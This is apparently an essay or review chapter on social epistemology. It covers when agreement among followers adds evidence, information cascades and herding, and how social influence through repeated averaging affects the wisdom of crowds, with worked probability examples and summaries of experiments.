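Philosophers have argued about the same problem from the viewpoint of an outsider who sees many people agree and wonders how many to count. In 2001 Alvin Goldman argued that extra believers add no evidence if they would have followed their leader whether he was right or wrong. Their agreement counts only if it would be more likely if the belief were true than if it were false.

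Suppose a villager is right 80 per cent of the time about whether a wild mushroom is edible, and half of the mushrooms he judges are edible. When he calls one edible, the odds are 4 to 1 that it is. The odds stay at 4 to 1 no matter how many disciples agree with him, if they just repeat what he says. If a second, equally accurate expert judged the mushroom independently and agreed, the odds would rise to 16 to 1.

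Most followers are somewhere in between. If a neighbour looks at the mushroom before agreeing, she might agree 90 per cent of the time when the villager is right and 60 per cent of the time when he is wrong. Her agreement multiplies the odds by 90/60, to 6 to 1, and raises the chance that the mushroom is edible from 80 to 86 per cent. If ten neighbours checked independently and all agreed, the chance would rise above 99 per cent. So a follower who checks the leader adds evidence, even if she would never have reached a view without him.

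David Coady replied to Goldman that even people who do not check the claim may have been careful in choosing whom to trust. This is a good reply when the outsider doesn't know how reliable the leader is. If she thinks he is equally likely to be an expert who is right 80 per cent of the time or someone guessing with a coin toss, she should give his verdict a 65 per cent chance of being right. Learning that sensible people who have seen his record rely on him might persuade her that he is the expert. Her confidence would then rise to 80 per cent, but more followers could not raise it further, because their care in choosing him doesn't show which of his verdicts are wrong.

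Jennifer Lackey defended the followers more broadly. She argued that a responsible follower watches for signs that the person she relies on is incompetent, insincere or contradicted by other evidence, and would stop agreeing if she found any. The follower's agreement is therefore not automatic, even though her belief depends on the other person's. Zach Barnett later proposed considering how predictable the agreement was. On his proposal, if an outsider could have been certain in advance that two people would agree, their shared belief counts for no more than one person's belief.

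Goldman is right about disciples who agree with everything, but many followers are not like that, as Lackey argues. The remaining question is how often followers disagree with the leader when he is wrong, which has to be settled empirically. Unpredictability alone is not enough, since a follower who tossed a coin to decide whether to agree would add nothing. Followers who say they have checked may have checked very little, so a record of cases in which they dissented would be more informative than the number of followers.

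### Good methods for one person and for a community

So far, the members' answers have been combined by an average or a vote. In research, people also choose what to investigate, which is another reason a method can be good for one person but bad for a community. Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks (2011), in *The Independence Thesis*, examine the claim that rational individuals might form irrational groups and irrational individuals might form rational ones. "Independence" in their title refers to a logical relation between rules for individuals and rules for groups, not to uncorrelated errors.

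Mayo-Wilson and colleagues use a bandit model, in which scientists repeatedly choose among options with unknown success rates. For example, a doctor might choose between treatments and learn from her own patients and from the results of other doctors she is in touch with. The researchers call a method good if the chance of choosing a best option approaches certainty as the trials continue.

One of their examples is a scientist who usually chooses whatever has worked best so far but sometimes experiments at random, and does so less often as evidence accumulates. Working alone, she experiments with probability 1/n in round n. Those probabilities sum to infinity, so she never stops exploring and eventually settles on a best option. If she instead adjusts her rate of experimenting to all the evidence she sees, including other people's, then with one colleague who runs as many trials as she does,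 the probability becomes 1/n². These probabilities sum to only about 1.6, so she can expect fewer than two random experiments even if she continues forever. Her colleague does the same, and the two of them may settle permanently on an inferior option that either would have abandoned alone.

The opposite can also happen. Suppose each scientist has a favourite theory, tries it with probability 1/n, and otherwise uses whatever has worked best so far. A scientist working alone can easily get stuck, because if her favourite succeeds on the first attempt, it is also the best so far, and she may never try anything else. But in a connected community where every theory is somebody's favourite, the best theory always gets a fair trial. Its advocate's neighbours see that it works and adopt it, then their neighbours do, until everyone has learned of it.

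Mayo-Wilson and colleagues also consider a standard under which individual rationality guarantees group rationality. A scientist meets it if her method leads her to a best option whatever the people around her do, and a community made up entirely of such scientists always succeeds too. The converse fails, because the scientists with favourite theories succeed as a group even within a larger community that uses other methods, as long as they remain connected to one another.

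None of this requires anyone to hold less accurate beliefs. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues deliberately leave beliefs out of the model and judge scientists by what they do. A scientist who kept trying every option in turn forever would learn which was best, but they would still count her as a failure because she never settled on it. Likewise, someone can keep testing an unpopular theory while agreeing with her colleagues that it is probably false.

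The scientists in the model also exchange results rather than opinions, so the theorems are of little use for understanding a community whose members adopt a leader's conclusion without seeing his data. The standard applies only in the limit, so a community could meet it and still stay with the wrong treatment for a century.

In *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, Rich and Liu (2024) urge scepticism about real-world claims that irrational individuals have formed a rational group, and prefer to look for cooperation. Their suggestion fits the scientists with favourite theories fairly well. Sticking with a favourite looks irrational in a scientist working alone, but it is sensible if she knows that her colleagues are testing the alternatives and will share what they find.

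### Thinking for oneself for other people's benefit

If deferring helps individuals but hurts groups, working things out for oneself may be a service to others. Hazlett (2016) argues for this in *The Social Value of Non-Deferential Belief*, against the suspicion that people who prefer to think for themselves are selfish or egotistical. In his paper on non-testimonial belief, which reports Estlund's condition, he makes the case with an example about hostages. Their captor will free them if they correctly answer a hard true-or-false question in arithmetic. They are all equally decent at arithmetic. They can draw straws and let the winner answer, or work separately, compare answers and start again until they all agree.

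Suppose there are three hostages, each right 80 per cent of the time. If they draw straws and let one person decide, they have an 80 per cent chance of being right. If they work separately and each new attempt is independent, all three are right 51.2 per cent of the time and all three are wrong 0.8 per cent of the time, so a unanimous answer is right more than 98 per cent of the time. Hazlett then imagines that one of them, Elinor, finds the work dull and copies her neighbour's answer. The group now has only two separate attempts, and a unanimous answer is right 94 per cent of the time. Elinor is still right 80 per cent of the time, so her own accuracy doesn't reveal the harm to the group. Hazlett calls people like her "epistemic free-riders", a term from the political philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit.

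Deference also makes free-riding more tempting. *Dangers of deference* (2022), an online essay, argues that people who are going to defer anyway have less reason to look for new information. Suppose one of the leader's hundred followers could study the question and reduce the error of her own estimate from 10 to 8. If she defers to the leader by the best amount, studying reduces the error of her final answer by only about 0.1, so she will probably not bother. Yet if all hundred unbiased followers studied and reported their own estimates, the error of the group's average would fall from 1 to 0.8.

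Hazlett applies the point to elections. Voters who believe things on one another's word are less independent, and he concludes that beliefs people work out for themselves are, other things being equal, better for society. Voters who ignore friends who know more will often be wrong, but the preference he defends is weak. He says it never requires ignoring an expert, though it might require checking what she says when that is convenient. For example, a voter can accept a biologist's word that whales evolved from land mammals and then ask to see the anatomical evidence. In effect, he asks people to investigate more, which takes time but need not make them less accurate. He also excludes incompetent voters, who he thinks should rely on someone competent or not vote.

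His other argument is about legitimacy. He imagines a city, Testimonia, where an all-knowing and honest benefactor answers every question and everyone believes her. Its elections would always produce the right result, but he thinks they would be a sham because the benefactor would be deciding them. Someone could agree and still think that, for accuracy alone, the citizens should keep asking her.

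Dellsén (2020), in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, more explicitly separates what experts believe from what they report. He grants the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's objection that a person who trusts her own abilities should trust equally able and careful people as much as herself. An expert's beliefs should therefore take account of her colleagues' opinions. But a patient who asks for a second opinion wants the new doctor's independent impression of the symptoms and test results. Dellsén calls the view the doctor gives in that role "expert acceptance".

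Suppose a diagnosis is as likely to be true as false, and each doctor accepts it 70 per cent of the time if it is true and 30 per cent of the time if it is false. A diagnosis that two doctors both accept is true about 84 per cent of the time if they judge independently, but only 70 per cent of the time if the second copies the first. However, independent doctors agree less often, and both accept a true diagnosis only 49 per cent of the time. Dellsén acknowledges that autonomous experts may take longer to reach a consensus, and may reach one on fewer questions.

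Dellsén also offers a general proof that agreement among more autonomous experts is more reliable, but it depends on a strong assumption. He measures dependence by how much more often the experts all accept a claim than they would if they were independent. He compares two groups whose members each have the same chance of accepting the claim, and assumes that both groups are equally likely to agree on it if it is true. The more dependent group agrees more often overall, so all its extra agreement must occur when the claim is false. Dellsén proposes a weaker assumption for cases where this one fails, but when individual acceptance rates are equal, that assumption is equivalent to his conclusion.

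Without such an assumption, the result can be the opposite. Suppose two doctors both accept a true diagnosis 50 per cent of the time and a false one 10 per cent of the time. When both accept a diagnosis, they are right 83 per cent of the time. A more dependent pair might both accept a true diagnosis 60 per cent of the time and a false one still only 10 per cent of the time, so that when both accept a diagnosis, they are right 86 per cent of the time. The individual doctors can be equally accurate in both pairs.

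Copying does not produce that pattern. In the earlier example, it raised agreement on true diagnoses from 49 to 70 per cent, but it also more than tripled agreement on false ones, from 9 to 30 per cent. Doctors who show each other overlooked test results might well produce that pattern, and Dellsén would still call them autonomous, because he allows experts to change their minds after evaluating evidence for themselves. His argument is therefore strong against copying a colleague's verdict, but it gives no reason to keep experts from discussing the evidence.

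The benefits go mainly to people outside the field. Policymakers rely on what climate scientists agree about, and an astrophysicist who studies cosmic rays has to rely on particle physicists for much of what she uses. Dellsén adds in later work that autonomy has this value only in people whom others might consult on the question. A retired bus driver who influences no one's view of cosmic rays can simply believe the physicists.

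## Information cascades among people who decide in turn

When a doctor copies a colleague's verdict, her patient loses one independent opinion. The loss can be much greater when many people decide in turn and can see all the earlier choices, because after a few choices it may be reasonable for everyone else to copy. An information cascade is a sequence in which each person rationally copies earlier choices regardless of her own evidence, so later choices add no information. The standard model comes from *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992). In this model, people copy even though they are careful, have no desire to fit in, and face no penalty for standing out.

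### One person at a time

Suppose farmers decide one after another whether to plant a new seed. It is equally likely to be better or worse than the old one, and the same seed is better for every farmer. Each farmer has a private signal, the result of a small trial that gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time. The trials err independently, and each farmer can see what earlier farmers planted but not their trial results.

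Ann decides first and knows only the result of her own trial. If it succeeded, the new seed is 70 per cent likely to be better, so she plants it. If it failed, she doesn't. Anyone who sees her choice therefore knows how her trial went.

Suppose Ann plants the new seed. By Bayes' rule, each successful trial multiplies the odds that the seed is better by 7/3, and each failure multiplies them by 3/7. If Bob's trial also succeeded, the odds are 49 to 9, a probability of 84 per cent, and he plants. If it failed, his result cancels Ann's and the probability returns to 50 per cent, so he tosses a coin.

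Carol sees that Ann and Bob both planted. She knows that Ann's trial succeeded, but Bob may have planted because of a coin toss. If the seed is better, the chance that both would plant is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2) = 0.595. If it is worse, the chance is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2) = 0.195. Their choices give odds of about 3 to 1, or a 75 per cent chance, that the seed is better. If Carol's own trial succeeded, her confidence rises to 88 per cent. If it failed, her confidence falls only to 57 per cent, so she plants anyway.

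Dan sees three farmers planting the new seed, but he knows that Carol would have planted it whatever her trial showed. He has learned nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was in, so he plants too, and so does everyone after him. A thousand farmers may plant the seed because of Ann's trial and what little they can infer about Bob's.

If Ann and Bob choose differently, their trials must have had opposite results, which cancel out. Carol is then in Ann's position, and Dan is in Bob's. A cascade begins as soon as one option is two choices ahead of the other, so the order of the results matters. If the first two trials succeed and the next two fail, everyone plants the new seed, but if the first two fail and the next two succeed, nobody does.

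### How often a cascade is wrong

The chance of a wrong cascade follows from looking at the farmers two at a time. Let p be the chance that a private signal is right. The first two people both choose correctly with probability p(1 + p)/2, and both choose wrongly with probability (1 − p)(2 − p)/2. Otherwise, with probability p(1 − p), they choose differently and the next two people start again. The chance that the eventual cascade is wrong is therefore the chance that a pair starts a wrong one, divided by the chance that it starts any cascade at all:

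(1 − p)(2 − p)/[2(1 − p + p²)]

With p = 0.7, this is 0.39/1.58, or about 25 per cent. If 101 farmers with the same trials voted at the same time instead, the majority would be wrong in fewer than two of every 100,000 such votes.

| Accuracy of each signal | One person alone is wrong | The cascade is wrong | A majority of 101 independent voters is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 37% | 2% |
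| 70% | 30% | 25% | under 0.01% |
| 80% | 20% | 14% | under 0.01% |
| 90% | 10% | 6% | under 0.01% |

Watching others helps the later farmers, who are right 75 per cent of the time instead of 70. But they could have been right almost always if they had known how everyone's trial went. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of three decades of work, shows that people who see only choices get less than half of the improvement they would get from seeing the signals themselves, however accurate the signals are. Cascades also start quickly. With trials that are right 70 per cent of the time, the chance that ten farmers decide without starting a cascade is about 4 in 10,000.

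Some of the errors come from the coin tosses. If Bob and everyone else in his position followed their own trials instead of tossing a coin, later farmers could infer the results of those trials, and the cascade would be wrong about 16 per cent of the time rather than 25.

For the same reason, a slightly better-informed leader can make the group less accurate. Suppose Ann's trial is right 70.1 per cent of the time and everyone knows it. Bob would then follow her even when his own trial disagrees, as would everyone after him, so the group would be right only 70.1 per cent of the time. If her trial were right 69.9 per cent of the time, Bob would go by his own result, and the eventual cascade would be right about 81 per cent of the time. A leader who is right 90 per cent of the time would still make the group more accurate than in either case. The review by Bikhchandani and colleagues mentions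 an old precaution against this problem. According to the Talmud, judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted from most junior to most senior.

### Banerjee's restaurants

Banerjee independently reached a similar conclusion in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992). He imagines 100 people choosing in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. At first, everyone thinks A is 51 per cent likely to be better. Then each person gets a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A chooses first.

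The first person goes to A. The second person's tip cancels the first's, leaving only the slight initial preference for A, so she goes there too. She would have gone to A whatever her tip was, so the third person learns nothing about her tip from her choice, and all 100 people end up at A. If the second person had followed her own tip, the third would have chosen B, and so would everyone after. The second person chooses sensibly for herself, but her choice hides her tip from the other 98 people and so harms them. Banerjee calls this harm the "herd externality".

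His formal model is about discovery. Exactly one option on a continuous line is right, and people earn a reward only if they choose it. Some have a tip and others have none, and nobody can tell which of their predecessors had one. If α is the chance that someone has a tip and β is the chance that a tip is right, the chance that nobody ever finds the right option, even in an unlimited population, is

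(1 − α)(1 − β)/[1 − α(1 − β)]

Suppose people choose in turn and see the choices made before theirs. If half of them have tips and half the tips are right, the probability that no one chooses the right option is one third. If they all chose without seeing one another's choices, somebody in a large population would almost certainly find it. This failure is worse than a wrong majority, because no one ever tries the option that works.

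Banerjee shows that a large population would do better if the first few people couldn't see one another's choices. He also considers giving the first person to find the right option a larger reward, as academic research does. A researcher with a tip of her own would then need to see more people following a rival idea before she joined them, but a large enough crowd may still persuade her.

### What keeps evidence flowing

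A cascade requires people to see others' choices without the evidence behind them. If the farmers published their trial results, each new trial would add to the shared evidence, and they would eventually all plant the better seed. So uniform behaviour does not show that a cascade has occurred, since people who share all their evidence converge too.

Finely graded choices can reveal evidence almost as well. If each farmer decided how much of her land to give to the new seed, a neighbour could infer her confidence from the acreage. Banerjee notes that when people state their best estimate of a quantity and lose more the further off they are, later people can work out the earlier signals, and the estimates converge on the truth. His model also offers a continuous range of options, but a near miss earns nothing, so people gain nothing by moving slightly away from somebody else's choice.

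Adding a few more options may not be enough to make people's choices reveal what they know. In the review's example, people choose a number between 0 and 1, the truth is either 0 or 1, and the penalty is the square of their error. Suppose signals are right 70 per cent of the time. If only 0 and 1 are available, the first person follows her signal, at an expected penalty of 0.3. If she can also choose one half, she does so whatever her signal, because the expected penalty is only 0.25. Nobody learns anything from her, so everyone after her also chooses one half. With five evenly spaced options, she would choose 0.25 or 0.75, which reveals her signal, and the typical error of the eventual cascade falls from 0.5 to less than 0.2. But if signals are right only 51 per cent of the time, even 49 options are no better than three, because one half is still the option closest to the first person's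 belief.

Very strong private evidence can also lead someone to go against the crowd. In 2000, Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen worked out when this eventually leads everyone to the right choice. They distinguished bounded signals, which have a maximum strength, from unbounded ones, which occasionally bring someone arbitrarily close to certainty. Suppose no private signal can multiply the odds by more than 3. Once earlier choices put the odds of one option being right above 3 to 1, nobody's own evidence can change her choice. With unbounded signals, someone might always have evidence strong enough to disagree, so each choice still reveals a little information, and eventually everyone chooses correctly.

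This result offers limited reassurance. According to the review, no one can empirically distinguish extremely rare strong signals from ones that never occur, and learning may be so slow that it appears to have stopped. If gathering private evidence takes even a little money or effort, people eventually stop doing it, and learning ends whether or not strong signals are possible.

### Why cascades are fragile

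The thousandth farmer in a cascade is no more confident than Carol was, because nobody between them has added any evidence. Suppose an agricultural college then publishes a report against the new seed. Such reports are right only 57 per cent of the time, so this one is weaker evidence than a single farmer's trial, but it is enough to make the next farmer reject the seed if her own trial failed. Later farmers can therefore learn something from her choice again.

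In 1992 Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how much occasional public evidence would help. When private signals are right 75 per cent of the time, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade about 81 per cent of the time. This rises to 86 per cent if, on average, one equally accurate signal becomes public per thousand people, and to 98 per cent if ten do.

They contrast this fragility with conformity that people enforce by punishing dissenters, which becomes harder to break as more people conform. They cite a possible example of a cascade that reversed, in a New Mexico village that adopted a hybrid corn yielding three times as much as the old variety. Between 1945 and 1947 the share of growers planting it rose from nothing to 60 per cent. Two years later it was 3 per cent, because the villagers had decided that the corn tasted worse. The example shows how quickly a popular choice can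 collapse, though it doesn't show that the growers had ignored private evidence against the corn.

Once a cascade has begun, new public evidence can only help, because the farmers' choices no longer reveal the results of their private trials. But a weak public report can do harm if it comes before anyone has chosen. If it is only slightly more accurate than a private trial, everyone follows it from the start, and the farmers are right about 70 per cent of the time instead of 75.

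Even a suspicion that circumstances have changed can end a cascade. In an example from Bikhchandani and colleagues, there is a 5 per cent chance that the better option has switched after a hundred people have chosen. The next person goes back to using her own signal, and the chance that the crowd changes its choice is more than 9 per cent. The researchers propose this as an explanation of fads.

### Counting the same evidence many times

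All of this assumes that Dan realises Carol was only following the others. In *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings* (2010), Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin studied what happens when people don't realise this. They assumed that each person treats every earlier choice as if it reflected only the chooser's private evidence.

Naive farmers who see only what others planted make the same choices as rational ones but become far more confident. After ten farmers have planted the new seed, a naive farmer thinks that ten trials succeeded. The true odds that the new seed is better are about 3 to 1, but she puts them at almost 4,800 to 1, so the college's report would not change her choice.

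Naivety also removes the benefit of finely graded statements. Suppose each farmer announces exactly how likely she thinks the seed is to be better. Ann's and Bob's trials succeed, and the next three fail.

| Farmer | Her trial | Estimate if she allows for shared evidence | Estimate if she is naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | succeeds | 70% | 70% |
| Bob | succeeds | 84% | 84% |
| Carol | fails | 70% | 84% |
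| Dan | fails | 50% | 97% |
| Eve | fails | 30% | 99.9% |

Bob's 84 per cent already includes Ann's result. A careful Carol allows for this, but a naive Carol counts Ann's trial twice, once from Ann's announcement and again from Bob's. The double counting compounds down the line, and a naive tenth farmer counts Ann's trial 256 times. In this example naive farmers always end up agreeing with the first trial, so they are wrong 30 per cent of the time and become ever more certain. They do worse than rational farmers who see only others' choices, and no better than they would have done alone.

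Eyster and Rabin found that people who reason naively can settle on a wrong answer in situations where rational people never would, and that seeing others' choices can make naive people worse off on average. Such a wrong consensus is much harder to correct than a rational cascade, because its members have mistaken a few pieces of evidence for many.

### What people do in experiments

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the cascade model experimentally in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). They secretly chose one of two urns. One held two light balls and one dark ball, and the other held two dark balls and one light ball. Each participant privately drew a ball from the chosen urn, put it back, and then publicly guessed which urn it was after hearing the earlier guesses. Each draw had a two-thirds chance of indicating the correct urn, and participants earned money for correct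 guesses. Cascades formed in a little over 70 per cent of the rounds in which earlier guesses made one possible, and some of them settled on the wrong urn.

Later experiments suggest that people copy others less than they should for their own good. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 such experiments, with 29,923 decisions by 2,813 participants according to the passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *The Wisdom Of Others*. It used their results to estimate which choice would have paid best in each situation. A person who wants to be right should abandon her own signal once it is more likely wrong than right, but the average participant did so only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1. When following others against their own signal was the best choice, participants earned 53 per cent of what they could have, only slightly more than by choosing at random.

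The size of this mistake is disputed. In a comment also titled *Do We Follow Others when We Should?* (2012), Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel object that Weizsäcker estimated the initial odds and the accuracy of the signals from the data, although the experimenters had fixed both in advance. They argue that his test can therefore make rational choices look irrational.

If people do lean too heavily on their own signals, they may help those who decide later. Suppose trials are right 60 per cent of the time, and everyone follows her own trial until the odds against it exceed 2 to 1. When Ann and Bob have both planted and Carol's trial fails, she now rejects the seed, although planting it would be right 60 per cent of the time. But her choice reveals her trial's result, and a cascade starts only when one option is three choices ahead. If later farmers understand this, the cascade is right 77 per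 cent of the time instead of 63. The review describes a similar benefit from overconfident entrepreneurs, who act on their own information where others would have copied.

People in real groups may still copy each other enough to make the group less accurate. Frey and van de Rijt (2020), in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, asked people questions with two possible answers, such as which of two shapes was larger or which painting was a van Gogh. In the laboratory, groups of 10 to 14 answered 30 questions, according to *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative* (2020), a news item from van de Rijt's university, EUI. Some participants answered independently, while others answered in turn and saw how often earlier participants had chosen each answer.

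On the 25 questions that most people answered correctly on their own, the majority was right in 179 of 200 cases when people answered independently and in 160 when they could see earlier answers. Independent majorities did better in seven of the eight sessions and tied in the other. As in the cascade model, copying helped individuals, who were right more often when they saw earlier answers, but it did not help the group.

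An online experiment with groups of up to 100 people tested whether longer sequences would correct early mistakes. They eventually did on easy questions, but wrong majorities showed no tendency to correct themselves on difficult ones. A possible explanation comes from the model in Frey and van de Rijt's appendix, in which a group has only one stable outcome, with most people right, if its members give earlier answers little weight. If they give those answers enough weight, a second stable outcome appears, with most people wrong, and early mistakes can lead the group to it. This takes less influence on harder questions.

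The effect can reverse on questions that most people get wrong alone. In the groups of 100, majorities were right on only 9 per cent of such questions when people answered independently, but on 30 per cent when they could see earlier answers. The smaller online groups showed no such improvement, and Frey and van de Rijt had designed the experiments mainly for questions that most people get right. Still, the 9 per cent is consistent with the jury theorem. A few correct early answers can help by giving later people a reason to doubt their first impression.

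## What happens when people see each other's estimates

The farmers in the cascade model each choose once and never revise. In committees and research groups, people usually state a view, hear what others think, change their minds a little, and then hear the changed views. Whether this makes the group more accurate depends mostly on whose views people hear and who changes their mind the most.

### Repeated averaging

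The statistician Morris DeGroot published the standard model in 1974. Each person starts with an estimate and assigns a fixed weight to everyone she listens to, possibly including herself. Her weights add up to one. In every round she replaces her estimate with the weighted average of those people's current estimates. If x is the list of starting estimates and T is the table of weights, the estimates are Tx after one round and Tᵗx after t rounds.

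Suppose four neighbours guess the weight of a pumpkin. Hana talks to everyone, and the other three talk only to her. Each then averages her own guess with the guesses she hears, so Hana averages all four, while each of the others averages her own with Hana's.

| Round | Hana | Ivy | Jo | Kit | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 lb | 90 lb | 100 lb | 110 lb | 90 lb |
| 1 | 90 | 75 | 80 | 85 | 82.5 |
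| 2 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 85 | 87.5 | 84.4 |
| 3 | 84.4 | 82.5 | 83.8 | 85 | 83.9 |
| Eventually | 84 | 84 | 84 | 84 | 84 |

Hana adopts the group's average straight away, yet the group settles on 84 lb instead of 90. Her guess of 60 lowers three other people's estimates in the first round, and those lowered estimates then influence hers in the second.

A person's influence is the share of the final consensus that comes from her first estimate. It equals the sum of her listeners' influences, each multiplied by the weight that listener gives her, and she counts as one of her own listeners. Here Hana's influence is 0.4 and the others have 0.2 each. Hana's figure fits this rule because she gives herself a weight of ¼ and the three others each give her ½, and 0.4 × ¼ + 3 × 0.2 × ½ = 0.4. The consensus is 0.4 × 60 + 0.2 × (90 + 100 + 110) = 84.

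People who average in this way reach a consensus if everyone listens to everyone else at least indirectly. Somebody with the lowest estimate always listens to somebody with a higher one, so the gap between the lowest and the highest shrinks. The exception is a group whose estimates cycle, as when two people each adopt the other's estimate outright and so swap forever. They would converge if each gave even a little weight to her own estimate.

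### When a large crowd becomes accurate

If the four neighbours' errors are independent and have equal variance, the variance of their consensus is the sum of the squared influences, 0.4² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.28, times the variance of one person's guess. With equal influence, the sum would be 0.25. Hana's greater influence therefore reduces accuracy only slightly, leaving the consensus about as accurate as the average of 3.6 independent guesses instead of 4.

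A bigger group loses much more accuracy by having a hub. With one hub and 99 others, the hub has 34 per cent of the influence, and the group is about as accurate as 8.5 independent judges. With a million people, the hub still has a third of the influence, and the group is no more accurate than nine independent judges. If the hundred people instead stood in a circle, each listening to herself and her two neighbours, each would have 1 per cent of the influence, and the group would be as accurate as a hundred independent judges.

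Golub and Jackson (2007) proved in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* that everyone's opinion converges on the truth as a group grows if, and only if, the influence of the most influential member shrinks to zero. This general result assumes that people's first estimates have independent errors that average zero. To see why it holds when all errors have the same variance σ², suppose the most influential member has influence s. The variance of the consensus is at least s²σ², because that person's error remains in it, and at most sσ², because the influences add up to one and none exceeds s. So the group's error shrinks to zero when s does, but if s stays at a third, the group's typical error never falls below a third of one person's.

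Golub and Jackson show that when all ties are mutual and people weigh their contacts equally, things can go wrong only if somebody keeps a fixed share of all the links however large the network becomes. When attention is one-sided, much less of it can do harm. For example, every reader of a columnist might give 1 per cent of her weight to the columnist in each round and the rest to herself and other readers, while the columnist gives 99 per cent to her own view and 1 per cent to her readers' average. The columnist then ends up with half of all the influence, whether she has a hundred readers or a hundred million. If she ignored her readers, they would all eventually adopt her first opinion.

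Quick agreement is not evidence of accuracy. In the hundred-person network with a hub, disagreement roughly halves every round. In the circle, the most persistent part of the disagreement takes about 500 rounds to halve, but the group reaches a better answer.

People who follow DeGroot's rule count the same evidence many times, as the naive farmers did. The farmers' double counting gave extra weight to whoever spoke first. But when everyone has equal influence, everyone's evidence is repeated equally often, so the repetition doesn't make the average less accurate.

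The theorem assumes there is no shared bias, which no set of weights could remove, and that everyone starts with an estimate. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) considers people who start with no opinion and adopt the first one that reaches them. Suppose thirteen people stand in a circle and only three, standing side by side, know anything about the question. The other ten adopt the opinions of the outer two, five each, and nobody adopts the middle one's. The outer two then have roughly six thirteenths of the influence each, and the middle one has a thirteenth, even if all three are equally well informed. So a network that would combine everyone's evidence if everyone had some may use only a fraction of the available evidence when many people have none.

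### Less diversity and more confidence

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports the best-known experiment on this question. The researchers seated 144 Zurich students in separate cubicles, twelve to a session. Each student estimated six quantities related to geography and crime, such as the number of murders recorded in Switzerland in 2006, and gave five successive estimates of each. Most guesses were low, but a few were enormous. On two of the questions, the students saw nothing of one another's answers. On two they saw the group's average after each round, and on the other two they saw everyone's estimates. They earned money only for being close to the truth, so nobody gained by conforming.

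Lorenz and colleagues found that seeing other people's answers greatly reduced the spread of the estimates. The group's error, which they measured on a logarithmic scale because some guesses were enormous, fell only slightly, and the evidence for that fall was mixed. They concluded that the group had lost diversity without becoming more accurate.

The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range of estimates. It is most central when six of the twelve estimates lie on each side of it. When students saw others' answers, the smaller side had about one fewer estimate than when they did not. Somebody who consulted such a group would see close agreement, but the truth might well lie outside the range of estimates. The students became more confident. Lorenz and colleagues call this a psychological trap, because people took their convergence as a sign of accuracy.

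That criticism seems too harsh on the students. By the diversity prediction theorem, if the spread of the estimates falls and the group's error doesn't rise, the average squared error of individuals must fall. On average, the students' final estimates were therefore better than their first, at least on the logarithmic scale, and they had reason to trust them somewhat more. An outsider who counted the twelve final estimates as twelve independent opinions would make a more serious mistake.

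### Equal influence and a central person

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) reported in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* that social influence could make a group's average estimate more accurate. They recruited participants online and put them in groups of 40. In 13 groups, each person was connected to four others. In another 13, the other 39 people were connected only to one person, chosen at random. In eight more groups, members had no contact with each other.

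Participants estimated quantities such as the calories in a meal, the number of coins in a photograph, and the percentage of people in a crowd wearing hats. They first answered alone. Those in networks then saw the average answer of the people they were connected to and could revise their own, and they repeated this step once. The table gives the error of each group's mean, in standard deviations of the first estimates.

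| Group | First estimates | Third estimates |
|---|---|---|
| No contact | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Everyone has four contacts | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Central person pulls towards the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Central person pulls away from it | 0.84 | 1.01 |

In the groups where everyone had the same number of connections, the average error fell in 12 of the 13 trials. Individuals improved more than the group did. A typical person's error fell from 0.99 to 0.76, compared with a drop from 1.00 to 0.97 among people who revised alone.

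With equal connections, one might expect the group's mean to stay where it was, since people only move towards one another. It moved because they did not all move equally. Becker, Brackbill and Centola describe each revision as

new estimate = α × own estimate + (1 − α) × average of contacts

where α is the weight a person keeps on her own view. Suppose the truth is 100, four people guess 90, 60, 60 and 30, and everyone sees the group's average of 60. If all four keep a weight of 0.6, their estimates become 78, 60, 60 and 42, and the average is still 60. If the person who guessed 90 keeps a weight of 0.9, she moves only to 87, and the average rises to 62.25. In general, when everyone sees the same group average, that average moves by the covariance between the weights people keep and the estimates they started with. So it improves when the people who hold their ground are on the true side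 of it.

In the experiment, people with larger errors revised more, even among those equally far from the average they saw. The correlation was modest, at 0.25. People may have had some idea of how good their own guesses were, or those who concentrated on the task may have paid less attention to the others. The effect could easily reverse in a group where the least accurate people are the most stubborn, and in the researchers' simulations such groups became less accurate.

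In the groups with a central person, the group's mean moved towards that person's estimate. This pulled the mean towards the truth in 30 of the 57 estimates and away from it in the other 27. A central person could help even when their own estimate was less accurate than the group's mean. For example, if the truth is 100 and the group's mean is 80, a central person who says 130 is further off but still pulls the mean in the right direction.

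Because those cases nearly balance, the centralised groups did not do badly on average. Going by the researchers' figures, the error of the mean fell by about 0.05 standard deviations across all 57 estimates, almost as much as with equal connections. But results on single questions varied more with a central person, from a fall in error of 0.80 to a rise of 0.57, compared with a fall of 0.41 to a rise of 0.17 with equal connections.

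No central person could have been a dependable guide in this experiment, because people's errors on one kind of question were barely related to their errors on another (correlations of about 0.03 to 0.04). A group that could put someone with a record of accuracy at the centre might do better, for the same reasons that the unbiased leader was worth following.

### How both results can hold

The results of the two experiments are more alike than their titles suggest. In both, influence made estimates more similar and individuals more accurate. The Zurich students all had access to the same information about one another, so they had no designated leader, and neither did the groups with four contacts. The disagreement is about whether the group's pooled answer improved, and in Zurich it improved slightly.

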